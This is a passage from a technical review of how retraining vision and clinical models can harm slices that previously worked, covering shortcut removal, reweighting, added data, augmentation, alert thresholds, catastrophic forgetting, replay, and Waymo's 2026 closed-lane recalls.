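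Removing one shortcut strengthened others much less on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. The researchers retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images edited to remove one shortcut at a time. Altering textures raised the accuracy loss from changed backgrounds from 5.19 points to 5.66, and the loss from watermarks from 25.40 to 25.93. Adding watermarks to the training images cut the watermark loss to 5.78 but raised the background loss to 5.34. These increases are between 2% and 9% of the original loss, or about half a point at most. They could easily be seed noise, since the tables give one figure per method with no spread between runs. Altering textures also raised the watermark's effect on cartons from 30 points to 36, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so that increase amounts to three photos.

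Swapping the pretrained network made a bigger difference. SWAG, a model pretrained on 3.6 billion images, lost 19.8 points on artistic renditions of objects, while the standard model of the same size lost 50.4. But SWAG lost 10.4 points on backgrounds, nearly double the standard model's 5.4.

### Removing several shortcuts at once

Li and colleagues found that when a model is trained on images edited in every relevant way, the edits interfere with one another. For instance, altering an image's texture can make a watermark stand out more. Last Layer Ensemble keeps the edits apart by giving one shared network several final layers. One final layer learns from unedited images, and each of the others learns from images edited in one way, such as by swapping backgrounds. A further layer estimates which kind of edit a new image most resembles and weights the other layers' predictions accordingly.

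On UrbanCars, this reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, but accuracy on ordinary images was about two points lower than with standard training. On ImageNet, it cut the watermark loss to 6.18 and the background loss to 3.82, with overall accuracy almost unchanged at 76.25%.

The method needs a complete list of the shortcuts and a way to edit each one, but not a shortcut label for each image. The training data can't supply that list, as Alavi (2026) shows with a short proof in *Peel, Don't Whack*. Suppose shape and background both predict the label. Either could be the genuine feature, and the training data would be identical in both cases. On images where the two conflict, a classifier that follows shape is right if shape is genuine and wrong if background is, so its accuracies on those images in the two cases always add up to 100%. Making the list therefore requires someone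 to know which feature is genuine.

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025), which proposes a different way of removing shortcuts, argues that models overcompensate mainly because people fail to identify every shortcut. Li and colleagues' results with both sets of labels partly support this, but identifying every shortcut in a car camera's images is hard.

Images are also harder to edit when a dataset isn't made of separate layers. Alavi's method also retrains on edited images. It reached 94.1% on the worst UrbanCars group with exact edits, but only 72.0% with edits from image-generating software. Across the datasets Alavi checked, only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed an automatic check had actually changed the type of background.

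### Does the model rely more on the second shortcut?

Li and colleagues call the effect "amplified reliance" and leave the theory to future work. But a slice can get worse even if the model relies no more on the remaining shortcut. Alavi shows this for a linear classifier trained on unlimited data, where each cue adds weight to one label. If a cue matches the label with frequency q in training, that weight is ln(q / (1 − q)).

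One of Alavi's examples has a genuine feature that matches the label 80% of the time and three shortcuts that match it 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. Their weights are 1.39, 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41, respectively, and a positive total means a correct answer. On an image where only the 88% shortcut misleads, the total is 1.39 + 2.94 + 0.41 − 1.99, or about 2.7. Removing the 95% shortcut, which had outweighed the misleading one, sets its weight to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. The total becomes 1.39 + 0.41 − 1.99, or about −0.2, so the answer is now wrong.

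On images where all three shortcuts mislead, the same fix moves the total from −4.0 to −1.0, which is still wrong but closer to correct. Alavi proves that in this model, removing another shortcut never makes the worst combination worse, although it can make other combinations worse. UrbanCars fits this pattern. With background labels, accuracy fell where only the object was unusual but rose from 28.4% to 39.5% where both the object and the background were unusual. A team tracking only its worst slice would therefore have approved the update.

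Removing one shortcut can increase a model's reliance on another. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) studies linear regression with fewer training examples than features. In one case, a genuine feature and two shortcuts all equal 1 in the only training example, and the target is 2. Any three weights that add up to 2 fit this example exactly, but training of this kind tends towards the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which are 2/3 each. Deleting one shortcut raises the other two weights to 1 each, so a change in the remaining shortcut moves the prediction 50% more than before.

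A mild version of this effect appeared in celebrity photos, with a small network trained on 1,000 labelled examples to predict whether someone wears lipstick. Removing hair colour as a cue but leaving earrings as one lowered accuracy from 37.0% to 33.3% for people with earrings and no lipstick, the group most harmed when the network relies on earrings.

These results differ because they rest on different assumptions. Alavi assumes unlimited data, which determine every weight. In Khani and Liang's setting, many sets of weights fit the data equally well, and removing a shortcut changes which set is smallest. Alavi also assumes that the cues are independent once the label is known. Real cues often occur together, as darkness and headlight glare do, and removing one then shifts some of its weight to the other, even with unlimited data. Both effects probably occur to some degree in a detector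 fine-tuned on a few thousand night images.

Telling these two cases apart helps a team decide where to look. If the slice only lost the support of the removed shortcut, the old model already had the flaw, and testing that model on images where both cues mislead would have exposed it before the update. If the model's reliance on the remaining shortcut grew, part of the problem is new and will only show up in the new model.

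### How well the effect replicates

Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars with the original generator and trained three times per method. Standard training lost 8.3 points on unusual backgrounds, 10.1 on unusual objects and 61.4 on both. The background loss was about half of what Li and colleagues found. JTT cut the background loss to 1.2 and raised the object loss to 16.4, with standard deviations of 3.3 and 4.7 points. Those changes are in the same direction as in the original, but three runs with that much spread don't establish their size. The relative losses are again misleading, because JTT's overall accuracy was 6.3 points lower than standard training's. Its accuracy on unusual backgrounds hardly improved, from 90.2% to 91.0%, while its accuracy on unusual objects dropped from 88.4% to 75.8%. Group DRO with both sets of labels reduced all three losses, as in the original. Alavi didn't repeat the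 runs with labels for only one shortcut, which had produced the most striking figures.

Alavi also pasted real birds onto real landscapes and added a watermark, so that both the background and the watermark were clues to whether the bird was a waterbird. Removing the background shortcut lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Removing the watermark shortcut lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Both drops were far larger than the variation over five seeds. Removing either shortcut raised accuracy on the worst group, and removing both raised it from 66.5% to 98.2%.

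The drops were much larger when the genuine feature was weak. Alavi trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in tiny images carrying four planted marks, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. The network could reach only about 73% accuracy from the animals alone. Removing a mark that had been helping, while another still pointed to the wrong label, lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average. The ImageNet effects may be so small partly because a pretrained ImageNet classifier recognises most objects well without help from shortcuts.

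Other results suggest that the trade is avoidable. In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024), Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues retrain a model's last layer on the images with the highest and lowest losses, without any shortcut labels. Their method reached 82.1% accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 73.1% for group DRO and 18.7% for standard training. On a second dataset, where they labelled only one of two shortcuts, it beat a method that used those labels, and its lead grew as the unlabelled shortcut became more predictive. This supports Li and colleagues' warning about partial labels and casts doubt on their finding that label-free methods do no better. But Ghaznavi and colleagues measure robustness by worst-group accuracy, which can rise while accuracy on another slice falls.

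ShortcutProbe, which also needs no shortcut labels, gives clearer counter-evidence in Alavi's runs. It reduced all three UrbanCars losses to about three points and raised accuracy on every slice with an unusual cue. However, accuracy fell by about five points on ordinary images, the most common slice. This is still a slice-level regression, though it may be a good trade in a safety application.

There is less evidence from real medical images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model Bias*, mapped which regions of each image contributed to a shortcut and grouped similar maps together. In chest X-rays, skin photographs and tissue slides, they found several distinct patterns within one dataset, with different error rates. Real data therefore do contain multiple shortcuts, as the effect requires,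 but the study didn't test whether weakening one strengthens another. *Mask of truth* (2024), which trained models on medical images with parts blanked out, suggests as an interpretation of its results that losing context may push a model towards shortcuts such as pacemakers. It didn't measure reliance on pacemakers.

Routine testing often can't show whether removing one shortcut strengthened another, because researchers usually check a repair on images without the shortcut they removed. According to the survey, this shows only that the model avoids the known shortcut. A more direct check is to alter one suspected cue at a time and see how the model responds, but the result depends on how the response is measured. In an experiment with eight planted marks, Alavi first counted how often altering a mark changed the predicted label. This test detected none of them in three of five runs, because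 the other marks were enough to keep the label the same. Measuring how much the score changed revealed all eight. For a pedestrian detector, the equivalent test is to paint out the zebra crossing and compare confidence scores, even when the model still draws a box around the pedestrian.

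## How can new or reweighted data harm slices that worked?

The night update could have made the detector worse at finding wheelchair users without weakening any cue it used to find them. Extra night images make night errors count for more in training, and the images may come from a supplier with different labelling habits. If the team creates them by darkening daytime photos, the darkening can erase details that other slices need. If there is a limit on false alarms, more of them at night can force a stricter detection threshold for every slice. Researchers have studied each of these effects, although some of the best evidence comes from patient records rather than images.

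### Giving a weak slice more weight

Training minimises the total penalty over all training images. A team can give a weak slice more weight by multiplying its penalties by a constant or by showing its images more often. Adding new images of the slice has a similar effect because it raises the slice's share of the total.

A small example shows how this can hurt another slice. Suppose the training set contains 120 faint upright shapes that look alike to the detector, so it has to give them all the same score, p. Of these, 100 come from daytime images, where 20 are pedestrians and the rest are posts and signs. The other 20 come from night images, where 16 are pedestrians. The cross-entropy penalty is −ln p for each pedestrian and −ln(1 − p) for anything else, so the total is lowest when p equals the share of pedestrians, 36 out of 120, or 0.30.

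Now the team gives night images five times the weight. The 20 night shapes then count as 100, including 80 pedestrians, so the best score becomes 100 out of 200, or 0.50.

| Penalty | Score 0.30 | Score 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 daytime shapes | 52.6 | 69.3 |
| 20 night shapes | 20.7 | 13.9 |
| Total, equal weights | 73.3 | 83.2 |
| Total, night counted five times | 156.1 | 138.6 |

With the new weights, training raises the score to 0.50, although this increases the daytime penalty by about a third. At a detection threshold of 0.4, the detector used to ignore all these shapes and now reports every one, including 80 daytime posts and signs. Adding weight to a slice where such shapes are rarely pedestrians would instead lower the score, and the detector would miss people.

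The harm arises because the detector can't tell the daytime shapes from the night ones. If it could, it would score them 0.20 and 0.80 under either weighting. Real detectors can tell such shapes apart to some degree, but not perfectly.

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured the harm from reweighting in simulated patient records. They used a standard formula that gives each person a weight equal to the share of people in their group, times the share with their outcome, divided by the share with both. In the worst case, a minority made up 20% of the population, and 13.5% of its members had the condition, compared with 10% of the majority. The overall rate was therefore 10.7%, and each minority member with the condition got a weight of 0.79 (0.107 / 0.135). After reweighting, the model missed an extra 6% of the minority's cases, or about 82 more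 per 10,000 minority members, while overall accuracy barely changed.

The two groups' miss rates moved closer together, but about three-quarters of that change came from the minority doing worse. Small groups suffer more because they have less influence on the overall rate. If the two groups had been the same size, the weight would have been 0.87. The labels in the simulation were accurate, and Ionescu and colleagues point out that if records had undercounted the minority's cases, the same formula might have corrected some of the error.

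*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) reports similar results for images, where methods meant to equalise error rates between groups did so by lowering accuracy for all of them. Even a classifier that guesses at random would have no gap between groups, so a team needs to compare each slice's score with its score under the old model, as well as with the scores of other slices.

Reweighting often lowers average accuracy only slightly. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compared class-balancing methods on two image and two text datasets. Average accuracy was nearly the same for all the methods except those that discarded data. But a small slice could have lost a lot of accuracy without the average showing it, as with the wheelchair users.

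### Adding data from another source

A team that has used all its own night images may buy more from a supplier, whose labels may follow different rules. Suppose the supplier's boxes for wheelchair users cover only the person, while the team's boxes include the wheelchair. If the smaller box has 60% of the larger one's area, a detector that learns to draw the smaller box will have an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.6 with the team's boxes. That counts as a detection at an IoU threshold of 0.50 and as a miss at 0.75.

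Data from a new source can also create a shortcut, since the source itself may predict the label. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, studied this with four public collections of chest X-rays, each from a different hospital. For each of nine labels, such as pneumonia, they trained a classifier on one hospital's images and another on those images plus a second hospital's, three times each. They tested both classifiers on images from both hospitals, divided into four slices by hospital and by whether the patient had the condition. In 47 of 108 combinations of label and hospitals, adding the second hospital's data lowered the accuracy of the worst slice, even though half of the slices came from that hospital.

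Whenever the worst slice's accuracy falls, at least one slice has regressed, because the slice that is now the worst previously scored at least as well as the old worst. The count of 47 does not include regressions on slices that did not become the worst. But the count alone is weak evidence of harm, because random variation would lower the score in about half of the combinations even if the extra data made no real difference.

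The pattern of the losses is better evidence. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of images in the MIMIC collection and 1.3% of those in NIH, so a classifier trained on both can improve its predictions by recognising the hospital. It then gets more right among MIMIC patients with pneumonia and NIH patients without it, but fewer right among MIMIC patients without pneumonia and NIH patients with it. Accuracy shifted this way in 37 of the 47 cases. Recognising the hospital is also easy. A network using just an 8 by 8 pixel patch from the middle of the X-ray could tell MIMIC and CheXpert images from those in the other two collections 99.6% of the time.

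Extra data almost always helped with enlarged hearts but rarely with pneumonia, which was harder to detect. Compton and colleagues suggest that a classifier relies more on signs of which hospital an image came from when the disease is hard to see. They also tried discarding images until the condition was equally common in both collections. This improved the worst slice in 45 of the 47 cases where extra data had done harm, but in 12 of those 45 the classifier trained on one hospital was still at least as good. Where extra data had helped, balancing hurt the worst slice in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it removed useful images.

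Similar problems occur with intensive-care records. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) trained models to predict deaths at 12 hospitals. Extra data can reduce random error, but if the new source differs enough from the target hospital, the combined data represents that hospital less well. For one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. But adding the most similar hospitals also lowered accuracy for the worst-served patient group from 75% to 50%. At another hospital, the same selection method raised worst-group accuracy from 58% to 83%. Shen and colleagues attribute the loss to small samples, since each test set had only 400 patients.

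A follow-up suggests that such losses are hard to predict. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) found a hospital where extra data from any source improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly always lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". They tried choosing sources by the number of patients from the target group, by that group's share, and by similarity to the target hospital, but none of these reliably predicted how the group's accuracy would change.

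Accuracy depended on whether the model predicted the outcome at the right rate for each group. If a model predicts death for 12% of a group in which 5% die, at least 7% of its predictions for that group are wrong. Adding data from a source with a different death rate can shift the predicted rate for every group. A team can easily check for this by comparing how often the old and new models predict each label on each slice.

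### Altering the training images

Augmentation means training on altered copies of images, such as crops, mirror images or darkened versions. The copies keep their original labels, which the alteration can make wrong. If a team darkens a daytime photo to imitate night, a pedestrian in a black coat may become invisible while its bounding box remains. Training then rewards the detector for reporting a person in a dark area where none can be seen.

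Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, studied random cropping, which trains a model on a randomly chosen part of each photo. They trained 20 ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet at each setting, reducing the minimum crop size from the whole photo to 8% of it. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "academic gown" fell from 62% to 40%, and on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%.

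In a statistical test, 4.5% of the 1,000 classes did significantly worse with cropping at the 95% confidence level, but chance alone would produce about 5% if cropping had no effect on any class. At the 99% level, 2.6% did worse, compared with the 1% expected by chance. The effect also varied by architecture, and only 0.1% of classes did worse at the 95% level for ConvNeXt, a newer network. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, harmed far more classes, 30% for ResNet-50 and 79% for ConvNeXt.

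A team can inherit these losses from a pretrained model. Balestriero and colleagues pretrained networks on ImageNet with and without cropping, then froze them and trained only a new last layer on photos of plants and animals. Cropping during pretraining lowered accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%. A team that switches to a pretrained network that scores higher on average could therefore lose accuracy on a slice without changing its own data.

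Some of the reported harm from cropping came from faulty labels. ImageNet gives each photo one label, even if several would be right. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) rescored the classifiers with labels that allow several correct answers. On the 50 classes that cropping had hurt most, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 5 points to 1. For barn spiders, the strongest cropping now gave the best result. But 37 classes lost more than 4 points even with the better labels.

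The remaining losses come mostly from confusion between classes. If a crop of a car photo shows only a wheel, the classifier learns to call it a car and then mislabels photos of wheels. Kirichenko and colleagues found that about half of the confusions were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok, and a tenth were between unrelated ones, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

This explains why an obvious remedy fails. Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping the classes that had lost accuracy, but those classes went on losing it. The crops that harm "wheel" are of cars, so the cropping has to change for "car". Kirichenko and colleagues therefore reduced cropping for the 50 classes that the classifier had begun to report too often. They compared the strategies using the original labels:

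| Cropping during training | All classes | 50 worst-hit classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for the classes that lost accuracy | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Milder for 50 over-reported classes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The last strategy recovers almost half of the gap between strong and mild cropping on the 50 worst-hit classes, while the other classes lose about 0.2 points. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers picked those 50 classes for their losses on the same photos used to measure it.

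*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) describes a later training method that narrowed the gap between the best and worst classes on five datasets. The best class may have got worse, so the narrower gap doesn't rule out a regression.

### Competing for a limited number of alerts

Suppose the pedestrian detector is allowed only a certain number of false alarms per thousand kilometres. After retraining on the night images, it scores dim shapes higher, so it finds more people but also produces more false alarms. To stay within the limit, the team raises the detection threshold from 0.30 to 0.35. A wheelchair user in daylight who scored 0.33 both before and after retraining is no longer detected.

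The clearest measurements of such competition come from a clinical model that uses patient records, not from a perception model. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, studied 78,475 emergency department visits. The old model used vital signs and other basic data to predict, three hours after arrival, whether a patient would be admitted to hospital. The update added laboratory results, which 83% of patients had by then. As a control, the researchers also retrained the model on the old inputs.

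The laboratory results raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.802. If doctors reviewed the 20% of patients with the highest scores, they would see 38.4% of all admitted patients, compared with 35.9% for the control. But they would see only 4.2% of admitted patients without laboratory results, compared with 18.8% for the control. In a typical test set, that is 38 of 889 patients instead of 167. For each admitted patient without results who dropped off the review list, about three with results were added.

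Part of the loss came from competition for places on the list. In one variant, the researchers froze the old model and added only a term for the laboratory data. The untested patients kept the same order among themselves, but the list included only 7.3% of the untested patients who were admitted, because tested patients had moved above them.

The length of the list doesn't explain everything. With a fixed cut-off score instead, the updated model flagged more patients than the control but still caught only 5.8% of the untested patients who were admitted. Doctors tend to order tests for people who seem ill, so the model learned that a patient without results is probably at lower risk, which is true on average. The actual admission rate among untested patients was 22.7%, while the control predicted 33.9% and the updated model 26.7%. The update therefore estimated this slice's average risk more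 accurately but missed more of its sick patients, and it ranked patients within the slice no better than before.

The loss was almost the same at a second hospital, where the catch rate for untested patients fell from 22.6% to 4.9%. The loss disappeared when the researchers replaced the laboratory values with random numbers, so it came from useful information that only some patients had. A car could have the same problem if its team added a thermal camera that covered only the road straight ahead and then raised the detection threshold. Pedestrians at the edges of the view would keep their old scores, so the car could miss more of them.

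To remedy this, Siddappa and colleagues reserved the same share of the list for untested patients as the control had given them. The catch rate for these patients returned to 18.7%, and the list still caught 38.1% of admitted patients overall. But the catch rate for untested Black patients was still only 11.7%, compared with 14.2% under the control, so protecting a slice doesn't necessarily protect the smaller slices within it.

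### When the other slices are unaffected

Changing the mix of the data often does little harm. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested this by dividing each dataset into two slices, such as men and women. They built 11 training sets of equal size, raising one slice's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, so each image added to one slice replaced an image from the other. They fine-tuned nine models on each set.

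They then fitted a line to each slice's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on images with the condition and on those without it. These are the average gains in points as a slice goes from none of the training images to all of them:

| Dataset | How the images were divided | Gain in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Men or women | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays | White or non-White patients | −0.3 |
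| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 |
| Chest X-rays | Front or side view | 3.4 |
| Skin lesions | Men or women | 5.8 |
| Skin lesions | Central body or limbs | 8.2 |
| Skin lesions | Collection the image came from | 12.9 |
| Skin lesions | At random | −1.0 |

On chest X-rays, a model fine-tuned without any images of women did about as well on women as one fine-tuned only on images of women. On skin lesions, the collection mattered a lot. The random division should give a difference of zero, so differences of about a point in that dataset are probably noise.

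Three common explanations (a slice's rarity, the model's poor initial performance on it, and an unusual mix of labels) did not consistently predict which slices suffered more when their share fell. A better predictor was how differently the pretrained model represented same-label images from the two slices. If it represents them alike, what it learns from one slice also helps with the other. The correlation between this difference in representation and the effect of a slice's share ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 across datasets when the researchers fine-tuned whole models or trained them from scratch.

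Differences in how an image was taken usually separated slices more than differences between patients did. If that also holds for driving, a team adding night images should worry more about the shares of images with rain and glare than the shares with men and women. Wheelchair users may also be separated, because they look different from people walking. The team can measure this separation before it buys images.

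Alloula and colleagues also derive a limit on the harm. If the two slices' representations differ by at most ε for each label, changing the training mix can change a slice's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. For ordinary accuracy, this limit holds only if the two slices have the same mix of labels. Suppose that ε is zero, the slices are equally large, and 90% of one slice's images show a disease but only 10% of the other's do. A model that becomes more inclined to predict the disease can gain 32 points of accuracy on the first slice and lose 32 on the second, with no change overall. The harm in Ionescu and colleagues' simulation was of this kind, because the groups differed in how common the condition was. Balanced accuracy gives both labels equal weight, so it would not show such a loss.

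The experiments moved images between slices within a fixed total. A team fixing a weak slice usually adds images and keeps the old ones, which should harm the other slices less, but Alloula and colleagues leave that case to future work. They also found that a given change in a slice's share had about twice the effect when the share was below 10% or above 90%. Wheelchair users make up 1% of the pedestrians in the test set and probably no more in the training data, so they would be in the range where the effect is larger.

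## Why do failures that were fixed come back?

A bug fix in ordinary software is usually a few lines of code, which stay in place until someone changes them. But when a team retrains a perception model to improve recall on wheelchair users, for example, the improvement may come from small changes to a great many weights, and the next retraining will change those weights again for other reasons. The fix lasts only if something in the new training preserves it, usually the images that produced it.

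A later retraining can overwrite the fix, or the training images that produced it can be lost or have less influence. A failure can also seem to return when the fix covered only part of it.

### Fine-tuning overwrites earlier fixes

Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train only on new material, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network sums involving one, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right, and then taught it sums involving two. It quickly stopped answering the first set correctly. Early in the new training, it even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

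A detector with only two features shows how a fixed failure can come back. Suppose the features are a wheel outline and a seated body. The score is the sum of the weights of the features present, and the detection threshold is 0.5. After an earlier fix for wheelchair users, the weights are 0.6 for wheels and 0.4 for seated bodies, so a wheelchair user scores 1.0. But a parked bicycle scores 0.6 and causes a false alarm. The team fine-tunes the detector on photos of parked bicycles, with a target score of 0.

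| | Wheel weight | Seated-body weight | Bicycle's score | Wheelchair user's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuned on bicycles only | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Fine-tuned on bicycles and wheelchair users | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

In a model like this, training on an image changes only the weights of the features in that image. The bicycle photos reduce the wheel weight to zero and leave the other weight unchanged, so the detector now misses wheelchair users. The last row shows that some weights satisfy both goals, but training on the bicycle photos alone does not lead to them.

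Stopping sooner would also have helped. A wheel weight of 0.4 is low enough to end the false alarms and still gives wheelchair users a score of 0.8. Gentle fine-tuning therefore tends to cause less forgetting, though it may also teach the model less about the new failure.

Retraining from scratch on all the images avoids this problem because old and new images are mixed throughout training. It takes more compute, though, and doesn't guarantee that a fix survives. Even retraining on unchanged data produces negative flips, and some of these can be on inputs that an earlier update had corrected.

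### Training can lose an example several times in one run

Forgetting also happens within a single training run on unchanged data. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2019), Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues counted how often a classifier got a training image right and later got it wrong. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, the classifier learned about 31% of the training images and never forgot them. It forgot the others at least once, and some of them many times.

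The classifier tended to forget the same images whichever seed the researchers used, with an average correlation of about 0.89 between the forgetting counts from different runs. Many of these images were mislabelled or looked unusual for their category. The images it rarely forgot mattered much less, since the researchers could remove roughly 30% of the training set, starting with the least forgotten images, with almost no loss of accuracy.

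The images a team collects to fix a weak slice are probably often unstable, because the old model got them wrong and they may look unlike the rest of their class. Whether the released model handles them could then depend on exactly when training stopped. A team can check this by saving the model after each of the last ten training passes and counting how many of those versions detect each pedestrian in a separate test set for the fixed slice. If only six of the ten detect someone, the fix for that person is fragile, even if the released version detects them.

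### The data behind a fix disappears or loses influence

Suppose a team adds 2,000 images of wheelchair users to a training set, making up 1% of the resulting 200,000 images. Five later updates each add 100,000 images of other things. All the wheelchair images remain, but their share falls to 0.29%. If training length stays the same, the model also sees each of them 3.5 times less often. No one intended to weaken the fix, but Alloula and colleagues' results suggest that such a change matters more for a slice this rare than for a common one.

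Teams also delete images. A supplier's licence may expire, or a privacy rule may require the company to erase recordings of identifiable people after a set time. A less obvious risk is automatic cleaning, which often finds mislabelled images by looking for those the model keeps getting wrong. Toneva and colleagues' results suggest that such a filter would also pick out correctly labelled images of unusual things, so it could remove the photos that fixed a weak slice.

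Fixed failures can come back when the labels change, even if the images stay the same. If a new labelling guide requires one box around a wheelchair user and the person pushing the chair, the detector no longer learns to report the two separately. Missing labels can also cause failures, because training usually treats any part of an image without a box as background. If annotators mark only the vehicles in a new batch of night images, the detector is trained to ignore the pedestrians in that batch.

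### Replay and its limits

The usual defence is replay, which means keeping images from earlier fixes and mixing them into every later round of training, as in the last row of the bicycle table. Replay is easy to add to an existing training process but becomes harder to sustain as fixes accumulate.

Suppose a team keeps a fixed store of 10,000 replay images, split evenly among past fixes, and fills half of every training batch from it. After five fixes, each has 2,000 images and 10% of the batch. After 50 fixes, each has 200 images and 1%. If the store grows with every fix, the team doesn't have to cut the images kept for earlier ones, but training takes more compute. If each update adds 20,000 images and the team trains on everything so far, each pass over the data in the 50th update covers a million images, 50 times as many as in the first.

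If the store is small, a model that sees the same 200 photos of wheelchair users in every update can also memorise them and still get worse on other wheelchair users. Testing it on the stored photos would not reveal this, so a team needs to permanently reserve some images of each old failure for testing.

Liu, Schiele and colleagues (2023) found in *Continual Detection Transformer for Incremental Object Detection* that standard replay worked poorly on detectors built on the transformer, a widely used network design. Part of their remedy was to keep the training set's natural mix of labels in the stored examples. Storing equal numbers of every object makes rare objects look common, which can shift the detector's scores in the same way as reweighting.

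Replaying stored images to preserve one fix can also undo another if the images are missing labels. Suppose the stored wheelchair photos date from before the team began labelling electric scooters. Once the detector has learned to find scooters, replaying those photos trains it to ignore any scooters they contain. *Replay Consolidation with Label Propagation for Continual Object Detection* (De Monte, Dalle Pezze and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by filling in the missing labels on stored images before reusing them.

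*Teach YOLO to Remember* (De Monte, Dalle Pezze and Susto, 2025) combines replay with training the new model to imitate the old one's outputs. Using YOLO, a family of fast detectors, the method beat earlier ones by 2.1 and 2.9 points of average precision on two standard photo collections. This is good evidence that replay reduces forgetting when a detector learns new categories of object in stages, as in these benchmarks, but weaker evidence about repairs to a slice. A night fix leaves the categories unchanged, and an average over all pedestrians could rise while the wheelchair fix faded. The benchmarks also have few stages compared with a product that gets updates for years.

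### Was the failure ever fixed?

Teams usually fix a weak slice by retraining on the failures they have recorded. If all the recorded night failures come from streets with lamps, the retrained detector may do well on lit streets and still miss people on unlit ones. In that case the detector was never able to detect people on unlit roads, so when it misses a pedestrian on a dark country road months later, the night failure only appears to have returned.

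A small test set can make a weakness look fixed when it isn't. If a new model passes all 20 tests of a repaired weakness, its true failure rate on such inputs could still be as high as 14%, the one-sided 95% confidence limit. That limit applies only to inputs like the 20 tested.

True returns and incomplete fixes need different remedies. After a true return, the team should look for what the later update changed and restore the lost images or their weight. After an incomplete fix, it needs new images of the cases the fix missed. The difference also matters to people who relied on the fix. If a carmaker lifted a night speed limit after an incomplete fix, it should have kept the limit in place.

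When a fixed failure seems to come back, a team can look for the cause by running the version released with the fix on the inputs that the current version gets wrong. If the earlier version gets them right, a later change is the likely cause. If it also gets them wrong, the fix didn't cover them. This requires keeping every released model, and the software that prepares its inputs, in working order.

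This comparison can overstate the number of returned failures. The team selects examples because the current version missed them, so almost any other model will detect some of them by luck. Suppose the current version misses 40 wheelchair users and the earlier version detects 28 of them. To estimate how many of the 28 are true returns, the team can train the current version again with several seeds. If those models also detect about 28 of the 40, there is no sign that the fix has faded. If they detect about 10, most of the 28 are probably true returns.

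### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

In 2026 Waymo stopped its robotaxis from using freeways after they repeatedly entered closed construction zones. It fixed the software, but then had to take them off freeways again. The most detailed public account of the fix is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which NHTSA published with Waymo's own explanations.

In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures that included better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and on 8 June decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

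The remedy was mainly a software update, which Waymo installed between 16 and 29 June. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave avoiding them higher priority relative to avoiding other freeway hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures and let remote staff do more for cars that had entered one. The version of the report that NHTSA received on 17 June described the remedy only in general terms.

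Much less is known about the cause. Waymo wrote that the cars wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a planning error and the second a perception error, but Waymo didn't specify how much each contributed. The cause field in the report is blank. Waymo didn't name a software release in which the behaviour began or mention retraining a model.

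Waymo cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), citing the documents for a new recall, lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. A department spokesman noted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) that the latest incidents came after the corrective actions for the 18 May incidents. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the new recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

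These documents show that cars entered closures after the June remedy, but not whether the cause was a regression or an incomplete fix. An incomplete fix is plausible because the spring incidents differed, with cars passing signs on a ramp in April and driving between cones in May. Waymo also attributed the autumn incidents to unusual circumstances, which could mean closures that the June update didn't cover.

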